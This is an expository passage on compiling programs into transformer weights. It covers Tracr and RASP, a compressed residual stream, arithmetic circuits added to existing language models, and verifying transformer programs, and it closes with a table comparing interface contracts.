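*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that produces a transformer's weights without training, by translating programs written in RASP, a small language for the operations a transformer can perform. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP layer computes a variable is_x, which is 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages it over the tokens so far.

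The Tracr compiler gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves them throughout the network, so the frame condition holds by construction. It also works out which values each variable can take, which provides the contract's assumption. Tracr removes layer normalisation, which would be another source of interference.

The reserved dimensions are wasteful, so Lindner and colleagues trained a map that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The program above needed six dimensions instead of 14. But when they compressed a sorting program, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect while its internal format changed. The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each position in the sorted list, and the compressed one used a single number. This happened even though the loss penalised every departure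 from the original values, and it meant that the compiler's annotations no longer described the network exactly.

Newer compilers add programs to existing language models. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, put circuits for six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication into two models, one with three billion parameters and one with four billion. The circuits have their own dimensions, with no connections to the original weights. Adding these dimensions widened a stream of 2,560 numbers by 1,140 in one model and 2,555 in the other. Normalisation still rescales everything by an unknown factor, so each circuit carries a reference value beside its data. If the reference is 1 and the value is 7, a factor of 0.2 turns them into 0.2 and 1.4, and their ratio is still 7.

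The models answered 99.2% and 100% of 1,200 problems correctly, while the same models fine-tuned on 12,800 examples reached 42% and 62%. Their language ability stayed within a preset margin on all 14 planned tests. The circuits use at most 2.4 million nonzero weights.

People write these programs, so they can also verify them with existing tools. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate programs in C-RASP, a related language, into a form that standard model checkers accept. They also learn such programs from examples, so people do not have to write every one.

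### What each route requires

| | Protocol before training | Few connections | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One packet, of 4 to 128 numbers in the tests described | Every nonzero weight | Reserved dimensions for each variable |
| Assumption | The packet is valid, with no complete test for validity | Unstated, but sometimes discoverable | A list or range of possible values |
| Guarantee | Measured on packets from other networks | Average accuracy on a task | Exact, or approximate with a known method |
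| Frame condition | Only the packet crosses | Few outside connections | No other component writes to the reserved dimensions |
| Main cost | Labels for every shared meaning | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Someone must supply the program, and the stream gets wider |
| Scale tested | Small transformers and standard image networks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 2.4 million weights added to a four-billion-parameter model |

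Stronger contracts require more knowledge before training. A compiler requires the whole algorithm, so it works for arithmetic but not for writing an essay. Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model with Tracr. A protocol requires only the meanings of the values passed between parts, and training can find the rest. Sparse training requires neither, but people have to work out the meanings afterwards.

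A learned part can also have an exact interface with the rest of a model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) trains a small network whose calculations stay exact in a larger model's number format, then compiles it into layers added to that model. The small network's output reaches the larger model as ordinary tokens, which already have a public meaning. Nobody has defined such meanings for the information that a language model's middle layers exchange, and Bagheri names doing so as an open problem.
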